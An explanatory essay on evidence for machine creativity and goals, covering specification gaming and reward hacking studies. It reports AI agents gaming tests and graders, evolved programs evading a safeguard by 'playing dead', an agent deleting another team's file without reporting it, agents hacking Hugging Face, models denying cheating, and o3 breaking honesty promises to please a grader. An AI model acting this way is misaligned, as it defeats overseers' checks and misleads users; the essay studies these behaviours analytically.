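Suppose, using invented numbers, that a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system has broad creative ability and not just a knack for particular tests. Someone proposes a test that a system with the ability would pass 80% of the time. The test is poor because a system without the ability would still pass 40% of the time, by some narrow trick.

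The system passes. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.08 / 0.44, or about 18%.

The critic should still think the system probably lacks the ability, but should consider it nearly twice as likely as before that the system has it. Passing even a poor test is evidence of the ability whenever a system with the ability is more likely to pass than one without it.

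A failure would have lowered the probability to 0.02/0.56, or just under 4%. Before the test, the critic expects a pass 44% of the time and a failure 56% of the time. The average of the two updated probabilities, weighted by those chances, must equal the original 10%, and 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% does. So a critic can't consistently plan to count a failure against the machine but treat a pass as no evidence. If the test is worthless when a machine passes, it was also worthless when earlier machines failed, and the critic has to give up those failures as evidence. For the same reason, a critic who used weak chess programs to support a theory can't consistently dismiss strong ones.

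Now suppose there are five such tests with independent results, and the system passes them all. Each pass doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 9.

| Tests passed | Critic who counts each pass | Critic who dismisses each pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 47% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 10% |
| 5 | 78% | 10% |

At each step, the second critic can truthfully say that the latest test was flawed and that one pass proves little. But the small errors add up. This critic would sell a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if the system has the ability. After five passes the ticket is worth $78, so the critic would lose an average of $68 per sale.

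A critic can have good reasons to move less than the first critic. If the same trick works on all five tests, so that a system passes either all of them or none, five passes are no more evidence than one, and the probability should stop at 18%. For example, having read one set of books might help a system pass several tests of imitation. Real tests probably fall between the two extremes.

A critic may also give a machine less credit after looking at how it produced the result. Deep Blue's engineers knew how it worked, so nobody had to estimate the odds that it had general intelligence. Giving less credit is legitimate if an inspection shows that the method was a trick, but the fact that a machine used the method is not enough. People can seldom explain how a large language model reached an answer, so critics have less basis for discounting its results than they had with Deep Blue.

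How people choose tests also matters. If a company tries its system on ten of these tests and announces only that it passed one, the announcement is almost no evidence of the ability, because a system without it would pass at least one of the ten more than 99% of the time. Enthusiasts who pick the test after seeing the results make the same mistake as critics who do, and Tao's complaint that only successes reach the public applies here.

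A critic who has rejected five of their own tests for creativity believed each time that only a creative system could pass, and later decided that they had been wrong. If they were wrong each time, they have a poor record of judging which tasks require creativity, so they should have less confidence in the sixth test they propose and in their belief that machines will fail it.

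## Unexpected strategies and the question of machine goals

Some people who deny that a machine can create also deny that it can want anything, and the intentional agency condition links the two denials. When a program finds an unforeseen way to reach its objective, a critic can therefore reply that nothing in the program was trying to reach it. Whether that reply helps predict what the program will do next is a separate question.

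### Surprises from simulated evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs or small programs in a computer. In most of these experiments, the computer copied a population of designs with random changes, scored each one with a formula called a fitness function, and made more copies of those that scored best. A researcher wrote the formula, so the objective is on record, and the researchers reported first-hand what they had expected.

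| Objective | What evolved | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Karl Sims: high average speed over the ground for ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults | Limbs, or movement like a snake's |
| Peter Krcah: raise the block that started out lowest as far as possible | A heavy head on a long pole, which toppled and swung its foot into the air | Jumping |
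| GenProg, a program that repairs other programs: output with no numbers out of order | A program that always returned an empty list | A working sorting program |
| Robert Feldt: stop a landing aircraft with little stress on the plane and pilot | A force so large that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero | Slow progress towards smooth braking |

Krcah first scored each creature by the height of its centre of gravity, and some evolved into towers that scored well without moving. He wrote a second formula to close this loophole, and the toppling pole evolved under that one.

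*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. All four solutions in the table fit this definition. Whether they were creative depends on what "effective" means in the standard definition of creativity, which Lehman and colleagues adopt. For example, an empty list gets a perfect score on a test that checks for numbers out of order, but it is useless to someone who wants numbers sorted.

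Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then started to rise again. Ofria found that he had been using the same inputs in every test, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

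Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and copied themselves faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by comparing each program's copying rate with those of its ancestors.

Lehman and colleagues call this "playing dead", but note that evolution has no foresight or intentions. Only mutants that happened to stop copying during the test stayed in the population. This selection alone defeated two versions of a safeguard that a competent scientist had designed.

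These anecdotes were selected from 90 submissions, so they show that such surprises happen but not how often. Lehman and colleagues warn that people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, so the loopholes may seem more obvious to readers than they were beforehand.

### A boat race and a game of hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, with the game's score as its objective. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The engineers knew this but assumed that a high-scoring agent would also finish the race.

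The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. The engineers had missed that the layout of the targets allowed a boat to do this without ever finishing.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 at each moment when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. There was a penalty for straying too far, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The teams went through six stages:

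1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. Some 10 million games later, hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the play area before building their shelter.
5. After 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed on top of it and rode it to the shelter.
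6. Hiders locked all the boxes first.

Baker and colleagues had expected only four stages, so the last two surprised them. An agent could ride a box because it could push itself along even when off the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it.

The agents learned to build shelters and ride boxes through the same training and reward, but the researchers welcomed the shelters as tool use and listed box-riding among the unwanted exploits. Krakovna and colleagues place AlphaGo's move 37 and cases like the boat on a single spectrum. They call a surprising solution desirable if the objective captures what people want, and gaming if it does not. They add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Anyone who considers move 37 creative but not the boat's circling therefore needs a reason other than disappointment with the result.

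### How often agents cheat

Anecdotes cannot show how common this behaviour is, but several groups have now measured it in agents built on language models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

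The table combines figures from the tracker, from Faisal and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
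| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the loopholes alone cannot explain why one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. How developers train their models presumably makes a large difference.

Rates differ in other tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 models, found rates from 0% to 13.9%. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates cannot be used to rank models across studies, because each study offers different loopholes and defines cheating differently. Some of this behaviour has extended beyond tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*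 (2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Goals without consciousness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's goals without first deciding whether it is conscious. Under what he called the intentional stance, people may attribute goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen by supposing that it wants to win, without knowing its code. Attributing a goal to a stone does not help in this way, because people can already predict from gravity that it will fall.

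MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They start from a utility function, U, which gives a value to each outcome, and ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues U than by guessing at random. For a series of decisions, their measure is equivalent to

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( ln π_β(dₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/nₜ) ) ].

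At step *t* the system is in situation sₜ, has nₜ options and chooses dₜ. The term π_β(dₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the goal hypothesis gave to that choice, and 1/nₜ is the probability that a random guess gave to it. E averages over what the system actually does. For a single decision, the goal hypothesis predicts each option *d* with probability

π_β(d | s) = exp(β U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β U(d′, s)),

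where the sum runs over all the options. The number β stands for competence. At zero the prediction is pure chance, and the larger β gets, the more reliably the predicted system picks the best option. Using whichever β fits best means that a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, because exp(β) is 2, exp(−β) is 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a random guess it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

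| Chance that the mouse moves towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues note that its score could be given a minus sign. The calculation doesn't depend on what the mouse feels, so a wind-up mouse with a chemical sensor would get the same score for the same movements.

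The measure can also compare two guesses about what a system is pursuing. In a simplified boat race, the boat chooses between the lagoon and the course. If the targets are always in the lagoon and the boat always goes there, the hypothesis that it pursues points and the hypothesis that it avoids finishing both predict its choices perfectly. If engineers instead put the targets on the course in half of the races, and the boat goes wherever the targets are, the points hypothesis still scores 0.69. The hypotheses that the boat seeks or avoids the finish both score 0, because each predicts the same choice in every race and the boat chooses each option half the time.

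MacDermott and colleagues also found that reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. When they enlarged the area that counted as reaching the goal in a small simulated world, the best possible behaviour scored lower as evidence of that goal, because many other kinds of behaviour would also have succeeded.

This measure of goal-directedness has serious limits. Any system with fixed responses gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to compute a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Researchers have to choose which outcomes to look at, and may miss the one that matters. The score also covers only the situations tested, and calculating it requires running different behaviours in the environment. So far, researchers have calculated it only in small experiments.

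### Two bad inferences

Ofria's programs are a counterexample to the argument that a machine will not outmanoeuvre people if it is not really creative or does not really want what it is pursuing. The programs had no desires, and they got past his test twice. Whether a system outmanoeuvres someone depends on which strategies it can find and carry out. A person deciding whether to bet on a game against AlphaZero can ignore whether it enjoys winning and look at how often it wins.

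A better version of the argument would take "does not really want it" to mean that the system gives up when its first attempt fails, or loses track of a long task. Either would be a good reason to expect less trouble from it. But this is a claim about behaviour, which researchers can test, and arguments about machine consciousness do not support it.

A machine's novel solutions do not show that it has goals of its own, because a new method can serve an objective that someone else chose. AlphaGo played inventively, but people had set its objective, which was to win at Go. The boat's strategy surprised its engineers, but the boat was still pursuing the score they had chosen.

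Training can produce goals that nobody intended, but inventiveness is a poor guide to them, because either can occur without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin and learned to run to the right instead. Its developers had not intended that goal, and the strategy was unoriginal.

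Inventiveness is still relevant to safety. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may exploit a slight error in the objective with an intricate solution that a weaker algorithm would never find. The same error can therefore do more harm as systems improve, even if the systems have no goals beyond the ones they were trained on.

### The case against reading motives into outputs

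Sceptics have good reasons to object when people describe these systems as scheming. One is that a faulty objective often fully explains the behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to how people specified the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The boat did what its training rewarded, so attributing a hidden motive to it would explain nothing more.

Words such as "cheating" also suggest a motive that the evidence may not support. AISI, the UK institute, uses the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly says that an unintended solution spoils a test of ability because it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of the model's intent.

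Asking the model does not settle the matter. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in AISI's study would not admit to cheating when asked. These denials are weak evidence that the models were concealing guilt, and confessions would have been equally weak evidence of remorse, because either is more text from the same model. Training may also have made denials likely for reasons unrelated to what happened in the task.

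*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that the results were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt's wording. If rephrasing a request stops the cheating, a settled desire to cheat probably doesn't explain it.

These objections are strong against inferring a motive from a single transcript. A system could still have a stable aim in Dennett's sense if assuming that aim improves predictions of its behavior in new situations. AISI also considers cheating a concern whatever its cause, because it can mislead users when success is hard to verify, and more capable models might try harder to hide it.

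### Telling a stable goal from a one-off exploit

If a model cheats only because of one loophole, the cheating should stop when the loophole is closed, whereas a stable goal should continue to predict its behaviour in other settings. Gray Swan's 25 scenarios are a start, but an average across them can hide the difference. A model that cheats in 60% of runs overall might do so at that rate in every scenario, or it might always cheat in 15 scenarios and never in the other ten. The first pattern would suggest a general tendency, and the second might reflect 15 tempting loopholes. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) assumes that such a tendency carries over to more serious settings. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study that lends this some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved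 in more serious ways.

A system that pursues a goal should look for another route when someone blocks the first one. The hide-and-seek teams did this, but only over hundreds of millions of games, as training changed their settings. This is evidence about the training process, not evidence that one seeker could work out a new plan in the middle of a game.

For language models, the simplest obstacle is an instruction. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Most of the cheating therefore looks more like default behavior than a goal the models pursued despite obstacles. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions. These models are more likely to have a stable tendency to cheat, although some may just be bad at following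 instructions.

A model may carry an ability over to new tasks without being inclined to use it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models that researchers had trained on examples of exploits and then tested on 13 new types. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without the prompt, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%.

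In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating in groups of agents carries over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Seeing a cheat accepted clearly affected the agents' behavior beyond the original problem. But it also taught them something about what the people in charge allow, so they may have been adapting to the apparent rules rather than pursuing an aim of their own.

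When a grader (the automatic process that scores a model's work) rewards what the developers want, a model that does what its developers want will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then checked whether the copies behaved differently on the same task. They did not put the claims in the prompt, because a model might recognise them as a test and act accordingly.

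The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
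| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies had the same opportunity to break the promise, so opportunity cannot explain the gap. The later version followed what it had learned about the grader, much as the boat in the simplified race followed the targets when the engineers moved them. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly adopted even trivial style choices that the documents attributed to the grader, such as which kind of quotation mark to use.

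This is much better evidence of a stable aim than any single exploit, because the supposed aim correctly predicts opposite behaviour in the two copies. It does not show whether the model sought the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations. A model might reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.
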